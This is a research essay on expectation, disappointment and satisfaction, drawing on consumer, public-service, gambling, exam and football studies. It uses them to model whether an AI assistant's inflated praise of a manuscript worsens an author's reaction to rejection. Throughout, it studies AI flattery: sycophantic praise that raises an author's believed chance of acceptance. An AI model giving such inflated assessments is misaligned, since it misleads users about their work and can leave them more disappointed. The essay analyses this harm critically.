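Researchers disagreed about the direction of this effect before Oliver's papers. In 1965 Richard Cardozo had people evaluate a pen after giving them high or low expectations of it. Among people who had made little effort to get the pen, those with high expectations rated it lower. Among people who had made a lot of effort, the pattern reversed. Cardozo explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Someone who has worked hard for a disappointing pen can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the pen is good.

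Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, compared four accounts of what a gap between expectation and performance does to people's judgments.

| Account | Product worse than expected | Product better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation: the expectation pulls the judgment towards itself | Rated higher than it would be without the expectation | Rated lower |
| Contrast: the expectation pushes the judgment away | Rated lower | Rated higher |
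| Generalised negativity: any mismatch is unpleasant | Rated lower | Rated lower |
| Assimilation-contrast: small gaps pull, large gaps push | Rated higher if the gap is small, lower if it is large | Rated lower if the gap is small, higher if it is large |

Anderson's results fitted the fourth account best. A very large gap between high expectations and actual performance could lead to a worse evaluation than a somewhat smaller gap. If this holds for manuscripts, moderate inflation might do no harm or even reduce disappointment, while extreme inflation would increase it. But the account gives no threshold between the two, so we can't use it to judge whether an estimate of 35% is too high.

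Olson and Dover's coffee experiment supports assimilation. People who had been led to expect better coffee than they got were disappointed, but they still rated it higher than a control group without that expectation did. This suggests that advance praise can improve someone's opinion of a thing even when it disappoints them. The finding is not very secure, since Schiebler's history of the field lists a 1976 report by the same two researchers among the inconclusive results.

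How people acquire an expectation also seems to matter. *Disconfirmed Hedonic Expectations Produce Perceptual Contrast, Not Assimilation* (2004) notes that labels, advertising and other information about a product usually produce assimilation in ratings of how pleasant it is. Contrast is more common when expectations come from other samples people have tried. AI praise is verbal information about a manuscript, which would suggest assimilation. However, the paper's experiments produced both effects with verbal labels, so this is only a tendency.

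Cognitive dissonance explains assimilation only when a product disappoints. A pleasant surprise supports the decision to buy, so it should cause no discomfort. Schiebler thinks researchers have neglected a better explanation from the 1980s, in which people treat an expectation as a hypothesis and look for evidence that confirms it. Because taste is open to interpretation, a taster who expects smooth coffee can notice the smoothness and overlook the bitterness. An author can read reviewers' comments in the same way, but the word "reject" is much less open to interpretation.

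### Experiments on public services

Public administration researchers use the same model to study citizens' satisfaction with government services. In 2013, Gregg Van Ryzin gave people different cues about what to expect from a service and how well it performed. This design is useful because most earlier studies of citizens were surveys, in which people who expect more may also differ in many other ways.

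The replications are hard to summarise because researchers describe the original result differently. In a 2016 conference abstract, *Revisiting the expectancy disconfirmation model*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu wrote that Van Ryzin had not confirmed the effect of disconfirmation on satisfaction. They found no disconfirmation effect in any of their own three studies: a close replication, one with more extreme cues, and one that gave the expectation cue after the performance cue.

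In the third study, people's ratings moved towards the late expectation cue. After high performance, a high expectation led to fairly high satisfaction, and a low expectation led to much lower satisfaction. This is assimilation again, although nobody could have been disappointed in the usual sense, because the expectation came after the event. It also suggests that what an assistant says about a manuscript after its rejection could still influence the author's judgment.

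Two Chinese replications were more favourable to the theory. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory"*, repeated Van Ryzin's experiment in Hong Kong in 2017 and Shenzhen in 2021. Their results supported his, and they concluded that the model is promising in a variety of settings.

FORRT's replication database entry for the experiment, *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, lists Chen and colleagues' replication as successful and the published version of Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu's as mixed. According to the entry, the first two of Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu's three studies reproduced the original findings. If those findings included no effect of disconfirmation, as they did according to the conference abstract, then a "successful" replication is partly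 evidence against the theory's central claim.

A null result here could also mean either that expectations have no effect or that two strong effects cancel out. An experiment that randomises only the expectation can't distinguish these, because it estimates the net effect, b − c (or b − c(1 − a) if expectation affects perception). The distinction matters to a theorist, but much less to someone asking whether praise leaves people less satisfied overall.

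### What the pooled studies add

Schiebler's meta-analysis found that people with higher expectations tended to be more satisfied. This supports assimilation and goes against the simple warning against raising hopes. *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025) is a later journal meta-analysis on the same question.

Correlations can be badly misleading about the effects of inflated praise, however, because people usually expect more from things that are better. Suppose that satisfaction equals 10 − 0.2E + 0.8P, so raising expectations without improving performance lowers satisfaction. The table shows an ordinary café, an excellent one, and the ordinary café after a misleading advertising campaign.

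| | Expectation | Performance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary café | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Excellent café | 80 | 80 | 58 |
| Ordinary café, oversold | 80 | 40 | 26 |

A survey of the first two cafés would show that customers with higher expectations are more satisfied. But at the oversold café, raising expectations without improving the coffee makes customers less satisfied. Inflated praise resembles this third row because it raises the author's expectation without improving the manuscript. Experiments that change expectations while holding performance constant are therefore better evidence here than pooled correlations.

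The results also vary widely between studies. According to Schiebler, a 2001 meta-analysis by Szymanski and Henard found few study characteristics that explained the differences. Some relationships depended partly on whether the study was a survey or an experiment, whether the participants were students, and whether people compared performance with a prediction or with past experience. None of these explained why the link between disconfirmation and satisfaction was stronger in some studies than in others.

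The link between disconfirmation and satisfaction is often very strong, but Schiebler found them so closely related that the two measures might not be distinct. A customer who is unhappy with a hotel may say it was "worse than expected" simply to mean that it was bad.

### Subtracting scores or asking directly

Researchers have measured disconfirmation in two main ways. Some record people's expectations beforehand and subtract them from later ratings of performance, which gives a prediction error. Others ask people afterwards whether the experience was better or worse than they expected. Most have used this second method since Oliver's 1977 paper.

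The two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose one author estimates a 35% chance before the decision, is rejected, and then remembers having thought it was "a long shot". Another estimates 15%, is devastated, and says the rejection was much worse than expected. Counting acceptance as 100 and rejection as 0, the first author has the larger prediction error (−35 versus −15), but the second appears to have had the bigger shock on the direct question.

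Part of the discrepancy comes from memory. People who are asked directly can only compare the outcome with the expectation they recall, which may have shifted since they formed it. Schiebler notes that some researchers attribute the discrepancy to assimilation or contrast distorting the recalled expectation. That explanation is circular if disconfirmation is supposed to cause those distortions. Mood probably contributes too, because people in distress may exaggerate how far the outcome fell short.

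Subtraction uses the original expectation, but an analyst who relies on the prediction error alone assumes that one extra point of expectation does exactly as much harm as one extra point of performance does good. The prediction error also adds no new information within a group of rejected authors. Because they all have the same outcome, their prediction errors are just their expectations with a minus sign.

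### What polynomial regression adds

Polynomial regression avoids choosing between these measures. The analyst keeps expectation and performance as separate variables and adds their squares and their product:

S = m₀ + m₁E + m₂P + m₃E² + m₄EP + m₅P²

Researchers then estimate the weights from the data. If only the prediction error matters, m₁ will be the exact opposite of m₂, and the last three weights will be zero. Under generalised negativity in its simplest form, satisfaction falls with the square of the gap. Since −(P − E)² expands to −E² + 2EP − P², m₃ and m₅ are equal and negative, while m₄ is positive and twice as large. Researchers often plot the result as a curved surface, with satisfaction as the height above each combination of expectation and performance.

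The method can also detect the kind of turning point that Anderson found. Performance is constant among rejected authors, so the equation reduces to a curve in E. If satisfaction after a rejection were 50 + 0.4E − 0.01E², it would be about 54 for an author who expected a 15% chance of acceptance, 52 for one who expected 35%, and 38 for one who expected 60%. A straight line through these points would overstate the harm of moderate praise and understate the harm of extreme praise. An analyst would also need cubed terms to capture all of assimilation-contrast theory, including what happens when a product is better than expected.

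Schiebler used polynomial regression in an experiment that resembles the AI case. The experiment tested whether word of mouth about a product influenced the recipient's expectations, then their satisfaction, and finally what they told other people. Expectations did not affect satisfaction; only the product's performance did. This conflicts with the assimilation in Schiebler's own meta-analysis, and it suggests that AI praise might raise an author's expectations without making failure more disappointing. But the participants had much less reason to care about the product than an author has to care about a book.

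Polynomial regression doesn't establish cause and effect. Authors who give themselves a 60% chance may be more confident in general and recover faster for that reason. Researchers still need to assign the praise at random to separate its effect from that of general confidence.

### From products to rejected authors

In a consumer study, a customer's expectation, experience and rating are all about the same coffee. When an AI praises an author's manuscript, the praise is about the manuscript, but the author's expectation is about the journal's decision. Afterwards, the author may judge the decision, the manuscript, themselves, their life or the AI. Praise could affect each of these judgments differently.

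The hypothesis looks strongest for the decision itself. In consumer research, b is positive because people who expect more from a product start out more favourable toward it. It's hard to see why expecting acceptance would make anyone more satisfied with being rejected. If b is near zero for the decision, and the author can't misread the letter, then the net effect of expectation is about −c, and higher expectations make the rejection worse. The favourable correlations from consumer research may therefore be too reassuring.

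The manuscript is closer to the coffee because its quality is open to interpretation and the author has put a lot of effort into it, as Cardozo's high-effort participants had with their pens. Assimilation would leave the author with a higher opinion of the manuscript after the rejection than they would have had without the praise. They might be both more upset about the decision and more convinced that the journal was wrong. A study that measured only one of these reactions would miss the other.

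A rejected author who blames the journal may keep the flattering self-image that Rathje and colleagues found after conversations with sycophantic chatbots. If the author blames their own talent instead, their self-image can fall further because the praise had raised it. Oliver's model doesn't include blame, so it can't predict which will happen.

Life evaluation is likely to change least. If a writing career made up a tenth of the author's overall judgment of life, a 6-point loss of satisfaction with the career would lower life evaluation by 0.6 points. Satisfaction in Oliver's sense also differs from momentary affect, since people can be thoroughly dissatisfied with a kettle without feeling sad.

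The theory is also harder to apply to probabilities. A customer who predicts that a hotel will deserve seven out of ten can be exactly right, but an author who predicts a 10% chance of acceptance will be either accepted or rejected. Even a perfectly calibrated author therefore has a prediction error every time, usually a small negative one and occasionally a large positive one. Oliver's model was designed for levels of quality, and the formal models of disappointment from the 1980s handle uncertain outcomes more naturally.

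### When the AI is the object

Some recent experiments apply the theory to how people judge AI itself. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, studied emotional support after minor bad experiences such as rudeness or a disagreement with a colleague. In one experiment, 499 employed US adults first rated, on a seven-point scale, how much capacity for empathy they expected people and AI to have. The averages were 6.18 for people and 2.77 for AI.

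Everyone then described a bad encounter to the same chatbot, built on GPT-4o. Half were told that it was an AI, and half that they were talking to a trained person at a support hotline. Afterwards they rated its empathy from 0 (less than expected) to 100 (more than expected), where 50 meant exactly as expected. The average was 71.9 among those told it was an AI and 65.5 among those told it was a person. The low expectation had given the chatbot an advantage when it was presented as an AI.

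The advantage was much smaller than subtraction would suggest. Expectations for people and AI differed by more than half the scale, while the later ratings differed by about 6 points out of 100. The difference should have been far larger if both groups had found the chatbot equally empathetic and had compared it with their earlier answers. The label may have made the AI's replies seem less empathetic, which would be assimilation. Or people may have had a different standard in mind by the end, since the first question was about AI and people in general and the second was about one conversation.

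A similar experiment with 294 people added ratings of how well the support worked. The supposed AI scored 3.00 and the supposed person 2.59, and exceeded expectations statistically accounted for part of the difference. But participants gave both ratings in the same sitting, so those who liked the conversation may simply have marked both high.

In a further experiment, Raveendhran and Foulk compared the chatbot with real people, and exceeding expectations again predicted higher ratings of the support. But the AI and human groups did not differ significantly in how effective they found the support overall. This would happen if b and c cancelled out, with low expectations making the AI easier to like but also giving it a lower starting point. Real differences between the chatbot's replies and the people's could have the same result.

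Ratings of support are also different from feeling better. In an earlier experiment, 448 people exchanged one message with either an AI or a real person. Those who wrote to the AI were less afraid of being judged, but the groups did not differ significantly in negative feelings, anxiety or stress. The experiment measured all of these immediately after the exchange, so it can't show how anyone felt the next day.

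An AI that exceeds a low expectation is roughly the reverse of a manuscript that falls short of a high one, and the size of one effect does not predict the size of the other. The same person can also experience both. An author who expected a cold machine may be delighted by an assistant's warmth and give it top marks, then open the rejection letter having estimated a 35% chance of acceptance. The warmth that made the assistant better than expected also raised the author's expectations of the journal. High user ratings are therefore compatible with this harm, at least until the author connects the rejection with the praise.

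## Disappointment and prediction error

The disappointment models of the 1980s treat an outcome as the result of a lottery, which suits a journal's yes-or-no decision. Later researchers tested similar models on gamblers, students and football fans.

### Bell's model

Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, observed that $10,000 may please someone much more as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest prize. Most financial analyses don't capture this difference because they value an outcome by the money alone. Bell's 1988 chapter of the same title gives the example of a $5,000 bonus, which delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000.

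In the simplest version of the model, disappointment is proportional to the shortfall. Count acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, and let b be the author's believed chance of acceptance. (The letters in this section are unrelated to those in Oliver's model.) The expected outcome is then b. A rejection falls short of it by b, and an acceptance exceeds it by 1 − b, which gives:

- disappointment after a rejection = d × b
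- elation after an acceptance = e × (1 − b)

Here d and e measure how strongly the person reacts to bad and good surprises.

If praise raises an author's estimate of the chance of acceptance from 15% to 35%, the disappointment after a rejection rises from 0.15d to 0.35d, which is 2.3 times as large. It could still be small if the author barely reacts to bad surprises. The 2.3 figure also assumes that disappointment is proportional to the shortfall. If it grew with the square of the shortfall, it would be 5.4 times as large.

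Disappointment also scales with how much the author wants to be published. Suppose the AI system raises the estimate to 35% and convinces the author that publication would be worth twice as much as they had thought. The disappointment is then 0.70d instead of 0.15d, nearly five times as large.

Loomes and Sugden (1986) proposed a similar theory in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*. Each outcome has a basic utility, which is its value to the person regardless of what they expected. Disappointment subtracts from this utility, and elation adds to it. A rejected author loses the benefits of publication whatever the AI said, so its praise can only affect how disappointed they are.

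Both theories were attempts to explain choices. Bell's chapter describes someone who swaps a 50–50 gamble between $0 and $2,000, worth $1,000 on average, for a certain $950. The swap removes any possibility of disappointment. Loomes and Sugden showed that a simple disappointment function could account for many of the ways people's choices depart from standard theory. Success at explaining choices is only indirect evidence about feelings, because people may avoid a disappointment that would have hurt less than they feared.

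### Average feelings when the outcome is fixed

Praise also affects authors whose manuscripts the journal accepts, because good news is less of a surprise to someone who expected it. To include them, let q be the true chance of acceptance. A share q of authors feel elation and the remaining 1 − q feel disappointment, so the average feeling after the news is:

F = −(1 − q)db + qe(1 − b)

Collecting the terms that contain b gives:

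F = qe − b[(1 − q)d + qe]

The expression in square brackets is positive whenever d and e are positive, so F falls as b rises, whatever the true chance of acceptance. In this model, raising someone's expectation without changing the outcome makes them feel worse on average once they get the news.

The table applies this to 100 authors whose manuscripts each have a 10% chance of acceptance. Both d and e are set to 1, so one unit is the disappointment of an author who was certain of acceptance but is rejected.

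| | Believed chance 15% | Believed chance 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rejected authors | −13.5 | −31.5 |
| 10 accepted authors | +8.5 | +6.5 |
| Total | −5.0 | −25.0 |

Praise leaves the group 20 units worse off. Eighteen of those units come from the extra disappointment of rejected authors, and the other two come from accepted authors being less pleasantly surprised.

The result keeps the same direction whenever disappointment grows with the believed chance and elation shrinks with it, even if neither is proportional. It also assumes that praise doesn't change the outcome. If praise encouraged authors to improve their manuscripts, the gain could outweigh the loss. Adding the basic value of acceptance, also set to 1, turns the average into 2q − b. Praise that raised the believed chance from 15% to 35% would then leave the average unchanged if it also raised the true chance from 10% to 20%.

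The formula also leaves out everything people feel before the news. Taken alone, it implies that authors should expect nothing, since they would then avoid disappointment and feel as much elation as possible. Bell's chapter suggests that people who particularly dislike disappointment may learn to be pessimistic. But Gollier and Muermann (2006), in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*, proposed a model in which people also enjoy looking forward to a good outcome, so higher hopes bring more pleasure beforehand as well as more disappointment if the outcome is bad.

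### Happiness during a gambling task

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured feelings directly. They had 26 people make 150 choices in a brain scanner between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The following equation explained their ratings best:

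Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each Σ adds up the trials from the first (j = 1) to the current one (j = t). The terms are:

- **w₀** is the person's baseline happiness.
- **CR** (certain reward) is the sum the person received if they took the safe option.
- **EV** (expected value) is the average payout of the gamble, if they chose to gamble.
- **RPE** (reward prediction error) is the gamble's actual payout minus its expected value.
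- **w₁, w₂ and w₃** are weights that show how strongly each kind of event affects happiness.
- **γ** is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which gives older trials less influence.

The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five trials earlier had 8% of the effect of a pound just won (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08).

Expectation enters the equation twice. It raises happiness through EV and lowers it through RPE, because RPE is the payout (R) minus EV. For a single gamble, the two terms combine as follows:

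w₂EV + w₃(R − EV) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV

Oliver's model has the same structure but doesn't determine which effect is larger. In these data, the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value, so the overall effect of expectation was negative.

Suppose the weights are 4 happiness points per pound for expected value and 7 for reward prediction error. Someone who takes a gamble with an expected value of £1 gains 4 points from the prospect. If the gamble then pays nothing, they lose 7, a net loss of 3. If the expected value is £2 and the gamble pays nothing, they gain 8 points and lose 14, a net loss of 6.

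Another experiment with 21 people separated the two effects by hiding the results of half the gambles. A higher expected value made people happier even when they never learned the result. When they did learn it, happiness rose with the payout and fell as the expected value increased.

Rutledge and colleagues also put the task in a smartphone game and collected more than 200,000 ratings from 18,420 unpaid players. They divided the players into 92 groups of about 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and in 91 groups the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a preregistered replication by other researchers, mostly confirmed the laboratory results.

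In the original task, the gamble's result came six seconds after the choice, so the same happiness rating reflected both the pleasure of a good prospect and the pain of a bad result. An author may wait months for a decision. By then, any lift from the AI's praise has probably faded, and a rejection would lower happiness with little to offset it. This is an extrapolation, since the equation describes happiness during a session of small bets.

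The task also differs from inflated praise in a more basic way, because nobody misled the players. They could see the possible payouts, and the chance of winning was always 50%, so their expectations varied only with the payouts. The later study *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) is closer in one respect. Participants had to learn the chances of winning, which were unrelated to the size of the prizes. Their happiness depended on the gap between the result and their believed chance of winning, which is the same gap as in Bell's formula for a manuscript.

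Results can depend on which expectations researchers take into account. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence*, a preprint, describes an earlier study of perceptual decisions in which people felt better when they expected easy trials and when trials were easy, but not when trials were easier than expected. When the preprint's own experiment also included surprises about whole blocks of trials, only prediction errors affected feelings. Similarly, an author has expectations about a single submission and about a whole career, and the same decision letter can fall much further short of one than the other.

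### Students and their exam grades

Exam grades matter far more to people than bets of a few pounds. Villano, Otto and colleagues (2020), in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, followed 249 psychology students through a semester at the University of Miami. Soon after each midterm exam, the students predicted their grade by text message. Once they saw the real grade, they received a short survey about their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours, a method called ecological momentary assessment.

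The researchers chose their model using 93 of the students and tested it on the other 156. In the test group, prediction errors predicted positive feelings (coefficient 3.10, standard error 0.43), while grades had no detectable additional association with them (coefficient 0.21, standard error 0.21). Both predicted negative feelings, but the coefficient for prediction errors was about four times as large as the one for grades.

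A better grade still improved students' mood, because it made the prediction error more favorable. But among students with the same grade, those who had predicted a higher one felt worse. This is close to the comparison needed for the rejected author, who receives the same letter with or without the praise. In the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world*, Heller, who led the study, says the results show the importance of being realistic but aren't a reason to always keep expectations low.

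Villano and Heller (2024), in *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors*, used the same method with students in chemistry courses. The stakes were higher, because a student who failed introductory chemistry twice could lose the chance to study medicine. On average, the students predicted 70.9 points out of 100 and scored 70.0. The table shows the estimated change in positive feelings when a score differed from the student's prediction by 15 points. One standard deviation (SD) is the typical day-to-day variation in a student's own feelings.

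| Grade | On seeing the grade | 7.5 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points better than predicted | +0.71 SD | +0.14 SD |
| 15 points worse than predicted | −1.94 SD | −0.65 SD |

A drop of nearly two standard deviations is large, and about a third of it remained that evening. But the grade itself probably caused some of the drop, since students who fall 15 points short of their prediction usually have lower grades than students who exceed it by 15. Villano and Heller analysed prediction errors and grades in separate models, so the figures in the table don't isolate the effect of either one. We also can't convert 15 exam points into percentage points of belief about a journal's decision.

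The study's main question was whether depression changes these reactions. Of the 687 students with depression scores, 251 reached the threshold for at least moderate symptoms at some point in the semester. Unexpectedly good grades improved mood much less in students with more symptoms. Just after they saw the grade, the difference between depressed and non-depressed students was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.50). After unexpectedly bad grades, the difference was smaller (0.23), and the depressed students' positive feelings apparently fell slightly less. There was no similar pattern for anxiety.

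Depression seems mainly to reduce e, the response to good surprises in the earlier formula. For a manuscript with a 10% chance, this hardly changes the harm from praise, because 90% of authors never get the good surprise. The study therefore provides no evidence that inflated praise makes rejection more disappointing for depressed authors. However, the main analysis covered only positive feelings, measured against each student's own baseline. A similar drop could do more harm to someone whose baseline is already low.

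### Prediction errors about feelings

The prediction errors discussed so far are differences between a result, such as a payout or a grade, and what the person expected. Researchers also study emotion prediction errors, which are differences between how an outcome feels and how the person expected it to feel. In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity during a social learning task and found distinct signals for the two kinds of error.

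In *Emotion and prediction errors*, a commentary in the December 2025 issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues question whether emotion prediction errors can be separated from the emotions themselves. When Heffner and colleagues included both reward outcomes and reward prediction errors in one model, both predicted people's behaviour. When they did the same for emotions, only how good or bad people felt predicted behaviour. Vollberg and colleagues offer two explanations. A reported feeling may already include the reaction to a broken expectation. If it doesn't, emotion prediction errors may appear to affect behaviour mainly because they are correlated with feelings.

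Suppose an author predicts that a rejection would leave their happiness at 40 out of 100, but reports 20 after being rejected. The emotion prediction error is −20. But the 20 may be so low partly because the author had hoped for acceptance. If the author then gives up writing, an analyst can't easily tell whether they quit because their mood was low or because it was lower than they had predicted.

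The critique concerns behaviour in a social task, so it doesn't apply to the exam studies. A professor sets the grade without knowing what the student predicted, so the expectation can't already be part of the outcome. A study of AI praise would have the same advantage if it asked authors to estimate their chance of acceptance and then recorded the journal's decision.

### Football losses and domestic violence

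Disappointment can also harm people other than the disappointed person. In *Family Violence and Football*, Card and Dahl (2010) studied how men's violence against their wives and girlfriends changed after National Football League games. They combined records from 763 US police agencies with the results of 866 Sunday games played by six teams between 1995 and 2006. They measured expectations with Las Vegas bookmakers' point spreads, which predicted game margins accurately on average.

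Their model closely resembles Bell's. If p is the chance of a home win, the probability that a man in a conflict becomes violent is:

- after a loss: h₀ + αp
- after a win: h₀ − β(1 − p)

Here h₀ is the risk when the result is no surprise, and α and β correspond to d and e. A loss increases the risk more when the team had a better chance of winning.

Card and Dahl defined an upset loss as a defeat for a home team favoured by at least four points. These losses led to about 10% more police reports of violence at home between noon and midnight. Wicks's 2011 news release, *Crime and Football*, gives the same figure for the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. For comparison, reports rose by 29% on the Fourth of July and 8% on hot days. The usual rate was 0.85 reports per 100,000 people, so a 10% rise is roughly one extra report for every 1.2 million people.

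Reports of violence increased around the end of the game and did not change significantly in the hours before it finished, which is consistent with an effect of the result. Upset losses to a traditional rival raised violence by 20%, compared with 8% for other opponents. Reports followed expectations at kick-off rather than the half-time score, even though the half-time score predicted the result better. A poor score at half-time therefore didn't seem to prepare fans for the loss, though an author has months to adjust rather than an hour.

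The games most relevant to the praised author are those the home team was expected to lose. The home team won 32% of them, close to the author's own estimate of 35%. Violence was no higher after the team lost these games than after it won them. In close games, the effect of a loss was only a quarter to a third of the effect of an upset loss, and it could have been due to chance. Bell's proportional rule would predict at least two-thirds of the upset-loss effect, since home teams won about 50% of close games and 72% of the games in which they were favourites. The estimates are imprecise, but they raise the possibility that disappointment becomes serious only when people expect to succeed. Praise that raised an estimate from 15% to 35% might then do little harm, while praise that raised it to 70% might do a lot.

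Violence is an extreme reaction, however, and a loss could sadden many fans without making any of them violent. The comparison between expected and unexpected losses is also weaker evidence than the comparison between wins and losses. For a given point spread, the result of a game is close to random, so differences between wins and losses are probably causal. But expectations were not random, and favourites may attract different viewers, although Card and Dahl found that audiences were only about one percentage point larger for favourites than for underdogs.

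### Do losses weigh more than gains?

The exam and football studies both suggest that bad surprises affect people more than good ones. In the chemistry courses, a bad surprise initially changed positive feelings 2.7 times as much as a good surprise of the same size. Unexpected football wins did not reduce violence, and Card and Dahl found substantial evidence that fans react more strongly to losses. Rutledge and colleagues' equation can't test for this difference because it gives good and bad surprises the same weight.

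If d is larger than e, even accurate expectations lead to a negative average feeling after the news. When the believed chance equals the true chance, that average is (e − d)q(1 − q). With d at 2.7 and e at 1, an author who correctly believes they have a 10% chance would average −0.15 units. Praise that raised the believed chance from 15% to 35% would lower the average by 0.51 units per author, compared with 0.20 when d and e are equal.

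The ratio of 2.7 may exaggerate the psychological difference. A chemistry grade 15 points below the prediction could mean failing the course, whereas one 15 points above it might turn a good grade into a very good one. Some of the stronger reaction to the low grade would then reflect its larger consequences. After a journal rejection, by contrast, an author can usually submit elsewhere.

In the 2020 study, the effect of a prediction error also lasted longer on negative feelings, halving in 8 to 8.5 hours, compared with 6 to 6.5 hours for positive feelings. The surveys continued for only about 8 hours, so the estimate for negative feelings assumes that the effect would have kept declining at the observed rate. For football, most of the increase in violence occurred within a few hours of the final whistle. None of these studies tracked the effects of a single disappointment for several days,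 so they can't show whether one affects how people evaluate their lives or leads to depression.

### People who overpredict

Students chose their own predictions, so those who expected too much may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their feelings. Depression was one such difference in Villano and Heller's data. For each one-point increase on the depression measure, students predicted grades 0.39 points lower but scored 1.64 points lower. More depressed students therefore tended to overpredict, even though their expectations were lower. Comparing each student with their own baseline removes constant differences in mood between students, but not differences in how strongly they react to bad news.

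Ambition could have a similar effect. A student who needs a high grade to get into medical school may both predict one and be especially upset not to get it. Lowering the prediction would then do little to reduce the disappointment, because the student would still need the grade. Authors who believe in their manuscripts may likewise have more invested in them.

Feelings can also influence predictions. Villano and Heller point out that a student who leaves the exam distressed may predict a lower grade for that reason. The prediction may then change, since people often brace for a result by lowering their expectations at the last moment. Earlier results also affect predictions. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) notes that students revised their expectations more after good surprises than after bad ones.

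Experiments avoid most of these problems by assigning the expectation. Derksen, Konttinen and colleagues (2024), in *How the magnitude and precision of pain predictions shape pain experiences*, did this with electric shocks in two studies of 30 people each. Before each shock, participants saw a prediction such as "Low pain" or "Very high pain". They knew some predictions would be wrong. After the shock, they rated how much it hurt and how disappointed or relieved they were.

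A prediction of too little pain is a kind of inflated assessment, since it leads the person to expect a better outcome than they get. It made the shock hurt slightly less, which is assimilation, but people were also disappointed. This matches the split suggested earlier between a rejected author's opinion of the manuscript and their reaction to the decision.

Precise predictions caused more disappointment than vague ones. An assistant that gives a manuscript a 35% chance might therefore cause more disappointment than one that calls it promising, even if both leave the author with the same estimate. But the shocks came within about two seconds of the predictions, and participants answered on a scale from "very disappointed" to "very relieved". They may have felt the disappointment only briefly, or noticed it only because the researchers asked.

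## Feelings before the news arrives

Disappointment starts when the rejection letter arrives, but the author may have waited months for it. Someone who thinks acceptance is fairly likely may enjoy those months more than someone who thinks it is unlikely. Economists call this anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread people feel now because of what they expect later. If praise makes the wait pleasant enough, it could leave even a rejected author better off overall.

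People seem to value the pleasure of hoping for a good result. In an experiment with real lottery tickets, Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden found that a great majority would rather have one ticket for each of two draws than two tickets for the same draw. The expected winnings are the same, but two draws give people two periods of hope. However, some people may have disliked staking everything on one draw.

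### When optimism pays

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, argue that people can be better off with beliefs that are somewhat too rosy. In their model, happiness at any moment depends partly on the future a person expects, and well-being is the average of that happiness over time. The simplest case has two periods, with a payoff in the second:

W = ½ × (payoff the person expects) + ½ × (payoff the person gets on average)

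Optimism makes people feel better before they learn the outcome. But it worsens the outcome itself by distorting their decisions, as when an investor puts too much money into a risky asset.

A little optimism usually helps in this model because small mistakes near the best decision do almost no harm. Someone who should invest 50% of their savings but invests 52% will hardly notice the difference. The pleasure grows in proportion to the error, while the harm starts near zero and accelerates. For example, overestimating the chance of success by x might add x units of pleasure and subtract 2x² units through worse decisions.

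| Overestimate | Pleasure | Cost of worse decisions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.05 | 0.005 | +0.045 |
| 25 points | 0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 |
| 50 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60 points | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |

The loss from inflating an estimate starts small only if decisions can change by small amounts. The author who gives up a month's paid work once acceptance seems at least 25% likely faces an all-or-nothing choice. Raising that author's estimate from 15% to 24% has no effect on income, but raising it to 25% costs a month's pay.

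Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that people already have the best amount of optimism, with less bias where mistakes do more harm. If that's true, extra praise makes the author too optimistic. In the table, someone already at the ideal 25 points loses the whole benefit if an AI system adds another 25.

Their model also leaves out disappointment. In it, an investor whose bet fails is poorer, but having expected to be rich doesn't make the loss feel worse. Gollier and Muermann, whose model includes both the pleasure of anticipation and disappointment, find that a longer wait tends to raise the best level of optimism, because there is more time to enjoy the prospect. They also object that models without disappointment predict that everyone will be too optimistic about investments, when many households own no stocks.

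### Adding the wait to the manuscript example

Let a be the pleasure an author gets per month for each unit of belief in acceptance, and let T be the wait in months. An author with a believed chance b gains aTb while waiting. Adding this to the earlier formula for average feelings after the news gives:

Total = aTb + qe − b[(1 − q)d + qe]

Praise that raises b therefore increases the total only if:

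aT > (1 − q)d + qe

With a 10% true chance of acceptance (q = 0.1) and illustrative weights of 1 for disappointment (d) and 0.5 for elation (e), the threshold is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If a were 0.1, the wait would have to last more than 9.5 months for the pleasure of hoping to outweigh the loss when the news came. Over a four-month wait, praise that raised the estimate from 15% to 35% would add 0.08 units of pleasure, then reduce well-being by 0.19 units on average when the news came. For rejected authors alone, the threshold is d, because they have no elation to lose.

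Both sides of the inequality must measure the same kind of quantity. Since aT is the total pleasure over months, d must be the total disappointment for however long it lasts. If the author is miserable for one afternoon, d may be so small that the pleasure of even a faint hope over four months outweighs it. If the misery lasts for weeks, d is much larger, and hope must bring much more pleasure to outweigh it.

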